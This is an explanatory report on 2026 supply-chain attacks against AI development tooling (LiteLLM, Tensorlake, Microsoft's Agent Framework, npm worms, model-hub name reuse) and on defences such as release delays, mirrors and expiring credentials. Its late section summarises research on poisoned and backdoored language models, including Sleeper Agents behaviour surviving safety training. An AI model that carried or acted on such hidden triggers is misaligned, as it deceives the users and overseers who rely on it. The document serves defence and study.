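LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its pipeline. Its two founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why that exposed the whole project. They hadn't pinned Trivy to a fixed version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could see credentials meant for other steps. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were also long-lived secrets stored in that environment. Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their current understanding. LiteLLM had hired Mandiant, which investigated the Drift breach, to confirm the source of the attack.

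At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggests the attacker uploaded both directly, bypassing the project's pipeline, as the intruder at Cline did on npm. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the gateway's server file, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file. The code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor, according to *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), a notice to a security mailing list.

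PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, because its staff and PyPI needed until then to delete the files. Developers could also have received the malicious version indirectly by installing an agent framework or MCP server that depends on LiteLLM, and many of them may never have heard of it.

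Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the gateway with everything it needs, were safe because the image pins the version of each package it contains. Anyone who had stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier was also safe.

LiteLLM's notice doesn't name any company that lost data, but there is some evidence of harm. Wiz researchers, cited by Thoughtworks (2026), tracked TeamPCP's attacks on tools including Trivy and LiteLLM. They found that in each case the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems. The group also appears to have used stolen credentials on 27 March to publish a malicious version of Telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service.

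LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused new releases and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. It now runs its tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments and is moving to trusted publishing.

### Worms that publish themselves

With LiteLLM, people apparently chose each target and uploaded each malicious release, but a worm can automate both steps. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared on npm in September 2025, spreads. The worm steals a publishing token from an infected machine, lists every package the token can publish, adds its own code to each one and publishes new versions. Installing one of those versions infects the developer's machine, where the worm repeats the process with any publishing tokens it finds.

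The wave of 11 May 2026 began without a stolen token. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack, a popular set of packages for building websites, and the change triggered a job that could write to the project's shared cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the release job loaded the poisoned files from the cache. Cline's nightly release had the same weakness. The malware then read short-lived tokens from the build machine's memory and exchanged them for permission to publish. The releases carried valid provenance attestations because they had come from TanStack's own pipeline.

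In *Mini Shai-Hulud is back*, Silva counts 373 malicious versions across 169 package names in this wave. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, so other attackers could build their own variants. One of these variants was Miasma, the worm that activated when a developer opened a contaminated project folder.

Whether a worm like this keeps spreading depends on how many machines install each malicious release before the registry removes it, how many of those machines hold a publishing token, and how many packages each token covers. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the machines hold a token and each token covers three packages. A release that reaches 1,000 machines would then produce 60 more malicious packages. One that reaches 10 machines would produce 0.6 on average, so the worm would tend to die out. Registries can reduce installs by removing malicious releases quickly,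 and developers can reduce the number of machines with tokens by not keeping publishing tokens on their laptops.

### Tensorlake: installing the sandbox outside the sandbox

Tensorlake sells isolated environments where companies can run AI agents and the code those agents write. Its customers have therefore probably thought about what a hijacked agent could do. But they install Tensorlake's package on developers' laptops, servers and build machines, which are outside those environments and often hold cloud keys and publishing tokens.

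On 8 October 2026, someone published version 0.5.144 of the Tensorlake npm package with a credential-stealing worm inside. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients, gives the fullest account. The malware looked for npm and GitHub tokens, browser profiles, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of several AI development tools. It also tried to republish itself in other packages the victim could publish. It could read the address of the attacker's server from the Ethereum blockchain, so the attacker could change servers without releasing a new version of the package. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) linked the release to ChainDrop, an earlier campaign that used stolen publishing credentials.

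Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after it appeared. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute, so about 13 people or build systems would have downloaded it before then. npm later removed the release, but Mishcon de Reya doesn't say when, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. With the invented worm figures above, 13 installations would lead to fewer than one new malicious package on average, while the installations from an hour online would lead to about four. The accounts of the attack don't identify any victims.

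Like some variants of testmetest, the malware could delete the victim's files if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token too early.

Tensorlake's isolation wasn't broken, but it protected only the agents' work. To protect its own developers in the same way, a company also has to install packages in an isolated environment and keep important credentials out of it.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework: malware that asks for new tokens

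Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, someone published version 1.26.1 of the PyPI package with a credential stealer inside. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, but two minutes later the attacker published 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Quarantining a file doesn't cancel the credential used to upload it.

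Both releases relied on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally. In the background, the stealer copied environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN or SECRET. It also read the environments of up to 300 other running programs and collected credential files for Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), Docker, Git and Hugging Face. It sent everything to the attacker in a single web request disguised as routine usage data.

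The stealer also requested new tokens. Cloud services increasingly replace stored passwords with workload identity, which grants access based on the machine or job a program runs in. In Azure, a program can request a short-lived token from an address reachable only from inside the machine. Build services offer something similar to the jobs they run. A malicious package runs as part of the machine or job, so its request looks legitimate. The stealer tried to get tokens for Azure's storage, password vault and AI services, among others. Version 1.26.2 also requested identity tokens from GitHub's build service.

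StepSecurity cautions that the code only attempts these requests and that nobody has confirmed that a service issued any tokens. If one did, replacing every stored password would leave the new token working until it expired, so StepSecurity also recommends reviewing the cloud permissions of the affected machines and build jobs. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells managed development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential".

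None of the early reports explained how the attacker got permission to publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) says researchers suspect the attacker got into an account with publishing rights. It also says Microsoft made some repositories private while it investigated. The toolkit's source code was still closed at the end of November, and Microsoft couldn't give a date for reopening it, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

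Microsoft had already had trouble with credentials that stayed valid after a breach. In May, attackers published malicious versions of Durable Task, another of its Python packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials involved, and that the same attacker used them a few weeks later to plant the Miasma worm in the 73 repositories disabled in June. Nobody has publicly connected these attacks to the one in November.

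### What a day's delay would have avoided

A company can set its installer to ignore releases less than a day old. The table compares the three attacks. The download estimates are based on the assumption that people kept downloading the package at its usual rate.

| Package | Malicious versions | Usual downloads | Time before it was caught | Estimated downloads in that time | Victims publicly named |
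|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Nearly 97 million a month | About 40 minutes | 90,000 | None |
| Tensorlake | 0.5.144 | About 12,000 a week | About 11 minutes | 13 | None |
| Agent Framework | 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | About 6,900 a day | 31 minutes, then about 8 | 190 | None |

These estimates are rough and probably too high, because they include people who had pinned an older version. The 97 million figure comes from a personal news digest, *Malicious Code Found in LiteLLM PyPI Release 1.82.8* (2026). TechRadar reports around 150 downloads of Microsoft's malicious versions, which matches the 31 minutes of the first release alone. Even so, the LiteLLM attack probably reached far more machines than the others, because the package's popularity mattered much more than the few minutes' difference in availability.

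If the invoicing company's pipeline built the support application every 40 minutes, day and night, and always installed the newest versions of LiteLLM, Tensorlake and Agent Framework, one build would have fallen within LiteLLM's 40 minutes. The chance of a build during Tensorlake's 11 minutes would have been about 28%, and the company would almost certainly have installed one of Microsoft's two malicious versions. With a 24-hour delay, it would have installed none of the malicious versions, as long as npm removed Tensorlake's within a day of detecting it.

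A lock file, which records the exact version of every package a project uses, would have protected Microsoft's users unless someone had updated it during those 39 minutes. A project locked to 1.26.0 would have kept installing 1.26.0. A delay before adopting new releases covers the remaining case. IT-Administrator therefore overstates the problem in saying that lock files would not have protected these users.

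The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes also arrive late. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's packages have 2,000 new releases a year. One is malicious and is caught within a day, and 20 fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Delaying every release by a day keeps out the malicious one but leaves the company exposed to each of the 20 flaws for an extra day. If a person checks those 20 fixes and lets them through at once, the other 1,980 releases can wait with almost no downside. Thoughtworks also recommends a short review window, with a faster route for urgent security patches that somebody has verified.

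The person who confirms a fix on the project's website can also check that the new file doesn't add an install script or a `.pth` file. But the project's public pages may be unreliable after a break-in. During the LiteLLM attack, someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub report as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026). FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attacker controlled the author's account. It had also reported the package to PyPI, which quarantined it without the author's help.

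The LiteLLM case gives some support to the worry that attacks would be discovered later if everyone waited to install new releases. A developer reportedly noticed the attack by accident, when a memory problem made an installation fail. If every developer had waited a day, the failure would have happened a day later and the delay would have protected nobody.

The Tensorlake and Microsoft attacks suggest otherwise. StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, which all sell supply-chain security, caught the malicious versions of Agent Framework. Researchers caught Tensorlake's after only about 13 likely downloads, so they probably didn't depend on a customer's complaint. Companies like these can inspect new releases as soon as they appear, whether or not anyone else installs them. The worry that waiting delays detection is therefore a reason to support this kind of scanning, but a weak reason for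 an ordinary company to install new releases early. One company's decision to wait also has almost no effect on how quickly others detect an attack.

Scanners can also examine malware that stays dormant at first, but they may miss well-disguised code.

A waiting period counted from each version's release date would not have stopped Trivy's altered tags, because the version numbers were old. Dholakia and Jaff plan to add a waiting period. They also plan to pin tools by the fingerprint of their contents, which would have exposed the altered code.

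### Installing from an internal mirror

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a package registry. Developers, agents and build machines install from the mirror and cannot reach the public registry. The company can set its delay once, on the mirror, and it will apply to every install, including packages installed only because another package needs them. This would matter most to the invoicing company for LiteLLM, which its developers might use without knowing it.

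A mirror with a one-day delay would have kept all three attacks out of the company. LiteLLM's maintainers might have prevented the attack on their users by keeping an approved copy of Trivy in their own mirror.

A mirror has to hold back new releases to be useful. Some mirrors fetch a package from the public registry the first time someone requests it, then keep a copy. Such a mirror could have copied LiteLLM 1.82.8 during the 40 minutes it was on PyPI and kept supplying it after PyPI removed it. The company also needs a quick way to delete a version from the mirror when a registry reports it.

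The mirror can accept most new versions automatically after a day if no scanner has flagged them, so people only need to approve packages that are new to the company. It also keeps a copy of each package, which helps when the original disappears. After the Miasma attack, for example, builds that relied on one of Microsoft's deployment tools failed because GitHub had disabled the tool's repository.

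### Deleting the build machine after each job

The build service creates a disposable build machine from a clean copy, runs one job on it and deletes it. Any backdoor or running process left by malware disappears with the machine.

Deleting the build machine after each job would have helped most against Tensorlake's worm. The worm's token monitor would have stopped when the job ended, and an attempt to delete the user's home folder would have destroyed nothing of value. LiteLLM's backdoor wouldn't have survived either. Deletion would have made less difference against Agent Framework's stealer, which installed nothing permanent, according to Infobae. The stealer sent the stolen data in one request soon after Python started, probably long before the build service would have deleted the machine.

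Disposable machines also don't protect credentials while a job is running, so using one would not have saved LiteLLM's publishing credentials if Trivy had still run alongside them. LiteLLM's new pipeline prevents this kind of theft by running security scans and publishing in separate environments, so a compromised scanner no longer has access to the publishing credentials.

The invoicing company can also run all installation and testing in a job without credentials. That job passes the finished program to a separate publishing job, which installs no outside packages. The publishing job should not share a writable cache with the other jobs, since the attackers of both Cline and TanStack used a shared cache to get from one job to another.

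Developers' laptops are harder to replace after every task, but a developer can install unfamiliar packages in a disposable container, an isolated environment on the same machine. The protection is limited if the container can read the home folder or saved logins.

### Credentials that expire

Help Net Security reports that Paulsen recommends credentials that expire within an hour, along with mirrors, disposable builds and a list of approved outside addresses. He says a compromised package would then have very little to steal and nowhere to send it.

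Expiring credentials would have helped most in LiteLLM's case. The attacker stole long-lived publishing credentials through Trivy and later used them to upload malicious versions. A one-hour credential would probably have expired by then. TeamPCP has a record of using stolen credentials within hours, which suggests that a one-day lifetime would be too long. Expiring credentials might also have kept Microsoft's May breach from leading to the June one.

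Token expiry would have protected old tokens left on laptops from the Tensorlake worm. It would have helped less on a build machine in the middle of a release, because the worm tries to publish immediately, which is why the TanStack wave succeeded with short-lived tokens. A publishing token that covers only one package would limit the spread even if the worm used it right away.

Expiring credentials would have helped least against Agent Framework's stealer, because it could request new ones. The company also has to limit who can request credentials and what those credentials allow. On GitHub's build service, a job can request an identity token only if its settings allow it, so the company can enable this only for the job that needs it. On Azure, the company can let the machine that runs the agent read one storage folder and nothing else, and any token the malware obtained would have the same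 limit. Limiting outgoing connections would also have blocked the stealer's request to `webhook.site`, a public testing service that a build machine rarely needs to contact.

Even a pipeline with all these protections can put a malicious package into the finished product. If the invoicing company had built its support application with LiteLLM 1.82.8, the malware would have found little to steal in a build job without credentials. But it would have started again on the company's server, where the application holds its API key and access tokens and can reach the customer database. The company therefore needs the delay even if its build machines hold nothing worth stealing, and it needs the same narrow permissions and limits on outgoing connections on the server where the agent runs.

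## Verifying where packages and models come from: two naming flaws

Besides delaying new releases, a company can check where a file came from before installing it. Many packages now carry a provenance attestation for this purpose. In 2026, attackers got around this check by publishing through the projects' genuine pipelines. Researchers also found that a stranger could take over a trusted name on npm, and on the sites that host AI models, without stealing any credentials.

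### Publishing without a stored password

The attackers of Cline and LiteLLM used publishing tokens that the projects had stored. Trusted publishing makes those tokens unnecessary by applying workload identity to releases. The registry checks which pipeline job is making the request, then gives that job permission to publish. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced the npm version in July 2025.

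Suppose the invoicing company publishes its plug-in on npm. A developer first opens npm's settings and enters the name of the plug-in's GitHub repository and the filename of its release workflow, the file that tells the pipeline what to do. Each release then takes these steps:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs the token, which names the repository, the workflow and npm as the intended recipient.
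2. npm checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the recipient. It then compares the repository and workflow with the developer's settings.
3. npm gives the job a credential for publishing that package, which expires within minutes.
4. The job uploads the package together with a signed attestation.

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who wrote guidance on the method for package registries, recommends that registries exchange the identity token for their own credential, as npm does, and reject reused identity tokens.

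Most projects sign the attestation through Sigstore, a free public signing service. The job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, so nobody has to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where maintainers can search for releases signed in their name. Investigators can still read an entry after the registry has deleted the package.

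According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, npm creates attestations automatically only when the package and its repository are both public and the job runs on GitHub or GitLab. The invoicing company's plug-in would qualify, but software the company builds in a private repository would not.

### What an attestation claims

With invented names and some details left out, the attestation for the plug-in would say:

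```
file:      invoice-plugin-2.4.1.tgz
hash:      9f3c…
source:    github.com/invoice-co/plugin, commit 71ab…
workflow:  release.yml, on branch main
builder:   a machine hosted by GitHub
```

The hash identifies the file's contents. A customer can recalculate it from the downloaded file and check the attestation's signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the customer knows that this workflow produced this file from this version of the source. The attestation doesn't show that the source and the packages it depends on are harmless, or that the maintainers meant to release the file.

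SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that ranks build systems by how hard it is to falsify or subvert this record.

| Build level | Requirement | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build process produces a record of how it made the file | Forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Influence the build from inside, for example through a shared cache |
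| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Change the source code or the build instructions |

npm's automatic attestations reach level 2, according to SLSA (2026), the project's analysis of the May worm. This is enough to expose an impostor who publishes from somewhere else. The malicious version of Cline, for example, was uploaded with a stolen token from outside the pipeline, so it could not have had an attestation from Cline's own release job.

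Such a check works only if the installer performs it. npm installs packages whether or not they have attestations. pnpm, an alternative installer, has a setting that blocks a new version if its publishing evidence is weaker than that of earlier versions.

### Valid attestations on malicious releases

Attackers published malicious npm releases with valid attestations at least four times between May and September 2026.

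| Date | Package | How the attacker started the release | Warning sign outside the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | TanStack | Planted files in a cache that the release job used | The release runs ended in failure |
| 1 June | Red Hat's cloud-services packages | Pushed a counterfeit workflow to temporary branches | The release came from an unusual branch |
| 4 August | keyv | Pushed code to the main branch and made a release | No obvious sign in the build record |
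| 9 September | dforge-mcp | Pushed code and rewrote the release workflow | The workflow had changed shortly before |

npm's documentation says that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". The malware in the TanStack attack did extract one. Several reports said that TanStack's attestations met level 3. SLSA disagrees, because level 3 forbids one build from planting files in another's cache, and the attack depended on doing so. TanStack's own tests did find a problem and stopped the release runs, but the malware had already published the packages. An alert whenever a package appears during a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes.

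Level 3 would not have helped in the other three cases, because the attackers could change the source or the workflow. In the Red Hat case, BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that an attacker used a compromised maintainer account and never triggered the main branch's protections. npm's settings name a repository and a workflow file but have no field for a branch, so a counterfeit file with the right name was enough to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that the attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages within 72 seconds.

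The attack on keyv, a caching package with about 127 million downloads a week, spread much further. Someone took over the GitHub account behind the package, and within hours the Shai-Hulud worm had reached more than 1,280 packages, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. The first malicious releases had accurate attestations because the project's real workflow had built them from its real repository.

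The September attack hijacked a single MCP server and was not a worm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes how the attacker changed three lines so that any change to the main branch would start a release. The malicious version was the latest for about 35 minutes. Its code ran when someone started the server, so a scanner that watched only the installation would have missed it. The security company CloudSEK, which investigated, said, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

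A company can still get more from attestations by checking their contents. For Red Hat's packages, a rule that accepts releases only from the main branch would probably have rejected the malicious versions. SLSA's newer source track records whether a change received the reviews its project requires, so a customer could also reject a release if its source skipped a required review. That would help with keyv only if the project required review by a second person, and many small projects have one maintainer.

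Registries can require a person to approve a release before it becomes public. In npm's staged publishing, the pipeline uploads the package, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second proof of identity. Since September, maintainers can approve a package only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). New trusted-publishing settings allow staged releases by default, and maintainers choose whether to also permit direct ones. If they don't, an attacker who controls only the GitHub account can prepare a release but can't make it public. The maintainer still has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard if the release contains many expected changes.

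GitHub also changed its build service. It says jobs that untrusted outsiders can trigger now get read-only access to the build cache, which addresses the route the Cline and TanStack attackers used.

OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor login, as the safest method for many projects. It suits security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers. But npm automatically creates attestations only for pipeline releases, so users of packages published this way get no record of where the file was built. The method also requires the maintainer's computer to be free of malware, and CloudSEK suspects that the September attack began on an infected developer machine.

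### The npm flaw: trusting a repository's address

In the 2026 attacks above, the attacker first had to get into an account or a pipeline. Bloom Security found a way to publish other people's packages without access to either. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads.

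The flaw was that npm used only a name, such as `invoice-co/plugin`, to identify the repository allowed to publish. Someone else can take that name if the owner renames or deletes the account. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number that is never reassigned, and its identity tokens contained both the name and the number.

If the invoicing company had set up trusted publishing and later changed its GitHub account name to `clear-invoice`, a stranger could register the abandoned name `invoice-co`, create a repository called `plugin` and add a workflow called `release.yml`. GitHub would correctly confirm that the job came from `invoice-co/plugin`. Because npm checks the account's name and not who owns it, the stranger could then publish a new version of the company's package. Bloom's researchers did all this with a package and repositories they controlled.

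The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from the repository, so the exposed packages had trusted publishing settings that nobody had used. A maintainer could easily leave them unused by setting up trusted publishing, continuing to release with an old token and later renaming the account. GitHub also retires some names, including those of repositories that people had copied more than 100 times in the week before the owner's account changed. Myers says Bloom counted only names that a stranger could still claim.

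Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July. On 2 October, GitHub announced that an unused trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours. The first successful release within that time ties the setting to the repository's permanent number. A maintainer who later changes the repository has to create a new setting.

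npm still relies on the name for a short period, but an attacker would have to claim it within two days of the maintainer creating the setting. Help Net Security points out that GitHub has not said whether it retroactively locked in the number for older settings that had already published. If npm has always locked it in at the first release, as Myers's account implies, those settings were already safe. Maintainers can avoid the doubt by deleting any setting that names a renamed or transferred repository and creating a new one.

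npm could have avoided the flaw from the start. Larson's guidance, last updated in May 2025, two months before npm's launch, warns that names can change hands. It tells registries to look up the permanent number when a maintainer enters a name, and to store that number. PyPI checks the number of the account that owns the repository. GitHub had also fixed the same weakness elsewhere. GitHub (2026) announced in April that the identity tokens its jobs present to cloud providers would include permanent numbers, because a new owner of a recycled name could otherwise have reached the old owner's cloud systems. Repositories created after 18 June get the new format automatically, so a company with older ones should check which format its cloud settings accept.

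An attestation would have been a weak defence for customers, because the stranger's release would carry a valid one naming `invoice-co/plugin`. A customer who remembered the company's old account name would see nothing wrong. GitHub's attestations also contain the repository's permanent number, which a tool can compare with the number from earlier releases. But the flaw affected settings that nobody had used, so many of these packages may have had no earlier attestation to compare.

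Myers says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. Most of the packages were small, averaging roughly 670 downloads a month, or about one an hour. If scanners had caught a malicious release in about 11 minutes, as they did with Tensorlake's, often nobody would have downloaded it. Bloom argues that AI agents increase the danger because they install packages without anyone reviewing them. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work machine and nearly 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, adds that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The agent might have received a harmless version, so the case shows how an attack could reach a company but isn't evidence of one.

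### Reused names on model hubs

Developers download AI models from hubs, which work like package registries. The largest, Hugging Face, identifies each model by its owner's account name and the model's own name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that exploits these names in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

Suppose the invoicing company sorts tickets with a model called `tidy-ai/ticket-sorter`, which its program downloads by name whenever it starts on a new machine. If Tidy AI deletes its account, a stranger can register the account name `tidy-ai` and upload a different model as `tidy-ai/ticket-sorter`. The company's program then downloads the stranger's model, even though its code hasn't changed.

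The deletion would at first cause an error, which might lead the company to look for a new model. A transfer to another account is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new location, and everything keeps working. If Tidy AI's old account later disappears and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model replaces the redirect.

Unit 42 tested whether large companies had made the same mistake. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. The researchers found catalogue entries whose original owners had disappeared, registered the abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to the researchers. Deploying these models gave them access, with limited permissions, to the environments that ran them. Google then began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared.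 Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that others could reuse.

The npm flaw put everyone who installed a hijacked package at risk, and npm could fix it centrally by storing a permanent number. With models, the name sits in the code of each company that downloads one, so a company has to protect itself unless the hub retires old names. It can do so by asking for an exact version:

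```
load_model("tidy-ai/ticket-sorter")
load_model("tidy-ai/ticket-sorter", revision="4f8c1e…")
```

The first line accepts whatever the name points to today. The second requests a particular commit, which Hugging Face identifies by a fingerprint calculated from the stored contents. A stranger who takes over the name can't create different contents with the same fingerprint, so the program stops with an error. The company should also keep a copy on its internal mirror, because the pinned version may disappear if its owner leaves Hugging Face.

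Version tags have the same weakness as names, as the altered tags at Trivy and two GitHub add-ons show. GitHub disabled the add-ons in May 2026 because they contained credential-stealing code, then restored them on 16 September with the code still in place. SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks* reports that pipelines using version tags for the add-ons could run the malware again at their next job. Pipelines that named an exact commit from before the compromise would have run the clean code.

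### Model files that run code

A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Many models are saved in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call other programs, so an attacker can hide a command in the file, and it will run as soon as someone loads the model.

The safetensors format stores only a model's weights and a description of their layout, so loading a safetensors file doesn't run code from it. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, has also limited by default what a pickle file can do. Scanners can check older files, but attackers have found ways to get malicious pickle files past them.

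A safe weights file gives little protection if the model comes with a program to load it. Some models need custom Python code, which the user has to allow to run. In 2026, an impostor on Hugging Face copied the description of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released in April to remove personal details from text. According to The Hacker News, the copy included a loader script that fetched and ran malware to steal information. The impostor used a lookalike name, so a fingerprint would not have helped a user who had already chosen the wrong model. The invoicing company should check model names as it checks new packages, and should open unfamiliar models in a sandbox without credentials.

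### Model signing and inventories

Model signing ties a model's files to whoever published them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a fingerprint for every file in a model, lists the fingerprints in one document and signs that document, either through Sigstore or with the publisher's own key. Verification fails if anyone has changed, removed or added a file.

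The company also has to decide whose signature it expects. A stranger who takes over `tidy-ai` can sign the replacement model under their own identity, and a tool that checks only for a valid signature will accept it. If the company expects a signature from an email address and the address's web domain expires, someone else can take over that identity by registering the domain and receiving its mail. A publisher's long-lived signing key doesn't have this problem, but the publisher has to keep it secret.

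When a name turns out to be unsafe, the company has to find every program that uses it. An inventory of AI components lists each model with its source, version, fingerprint, licence and, where possible, its training data. Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. With such an inventory, the invoicing company could search for `tidy-ai` and find the ticket sorter in minutes.

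Inventories are less precise about models that a provider hosts. The support agent calls its model by name, so the company has no file to fingerprint and must trust the provider about which version answered. The company can record the exact version name, if the provider offers one, instead of a general name such as "latest". Training data is usually the least complete part of the inventory, since few developers publish a full list of their sources.

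### Weights trained to misbehave

A model with the right name, the expected fingerprint and a genuine signature can still misbehave if someone influenced its training. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training documents that teach the model a hidden response, often one that appears only after a trigger phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attack requires. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then random words. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. A hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size.

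For the largest model, 250 documents were enough, about 0.00016% of its training text, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the training data, it would have taken over 5,000 documents. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but they can't be sure that a developer will collect them or that the pages will pass its filters.

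It is unclear from these experiments how much risk real models face. Producing gibberish is simple and fairly harmless, and teaching a model to leak data or write subtle security flaws may take more documents. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues found that further training could weaken a hidden response, and that about 2,000 examples of ignoring the trigger nearly removed it, but a developer has to know the trigger to write those examples.

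*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ordinary safety training may not remove hidden behaviour from a model. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Because the researchers controlled all the training, the result applies best to a model from a malicious publisher, such as a stranger who has taken over a trusted name.

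*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) offers a partial way to detect such models. The researchers found that poisoned models tend to memorise the documents used to poison them. Their scanner prompts a model to output fragments of this text and uses them to reconstruct the trigger. It needs the model's weights, so a company can't use it on a model that a provider hosts. It also works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, so it may work less well on triggers for insecure code, which can take many forms.

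A customer who doubts a build of ordinary software can ask someone else to repeat it. SLSA describes independent rebuilders, who compile the same source on their own machines and compare the results. Few organisations can afford to retrain a large model, and a second training run would normally produce different weights anyway. A signed training record would accurately identify the data and the process but would not show whether the data was poisoned, just as the attestations for keyv accurately described malicious source code.

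An attacker who had poisoned the support agent's model would only need to put the trigger phrase in a ticket, and a filter looking for injected instructions might not flag it. If the invoicing company uses a model from a publisher it can't assess, it should let the model label tickets but not use tools.

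## Which controls would have stopped which attacks

In each of the earlier cases, a person or a program trusted something that an attacker could change or steal. The table compares six real attacks, two naming flaws that researchers demonstrated, and the invented ticket 4128. The time exposed is how long an intruder could use the access, or how long people could download the malicious file. The fifth column gives a control that would have kept the attack from reaching its victims, and who would have had to apply it. The last column gives a control that would have reduced the harm without preventing the attack.

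| Case | Misplaced trust in | Authority this gave | Time exposed | Control that would have blocked it | Control that would only have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | An issue title and a shared cache | Publishing Cline on npm | 8 hours | Release jobs without a shared cache (Cline) | A separate package name for nightly releases |
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens that a supplier stored | Reading customers' Salesforce data | About 12 days | Accepting the token only from Drift's addresses (customer) | An hourly limit on records |
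| Cursor marketplace | A file under Anthropic's extension ID | The developer's rights on a laptop | 11 hours | A one-day wait for each new file (customer) | Accounts without administrator rights |
| LiteLLM | A release under the real name | Every credential the program could read | 40 minutes | A one-day wait (customer) | Limits on outgoing connections |
| Tensorlake | A release under the real name | The installing user's rights and publishing tokens | At least 11 minutes | A one-day wait (customer) | Installing in a job without credentials |
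| Agent Framework | A release under the real name | Stored secrets, and possibly new cloud tokens | 39 minutes | A one-day wait (customer) | Narrow cloud permissions |
| npm naming flaw | A repository's name | Publishing someone else's package | About 14 months | Checking the repository's permanent number (npm) | Expiry of unused settings |
| Reused model names | An account name on a model hub | Running code where the model loads | Until the user pins a version | Requesting an exact commit (customer) | Loading the model in a sandbox |
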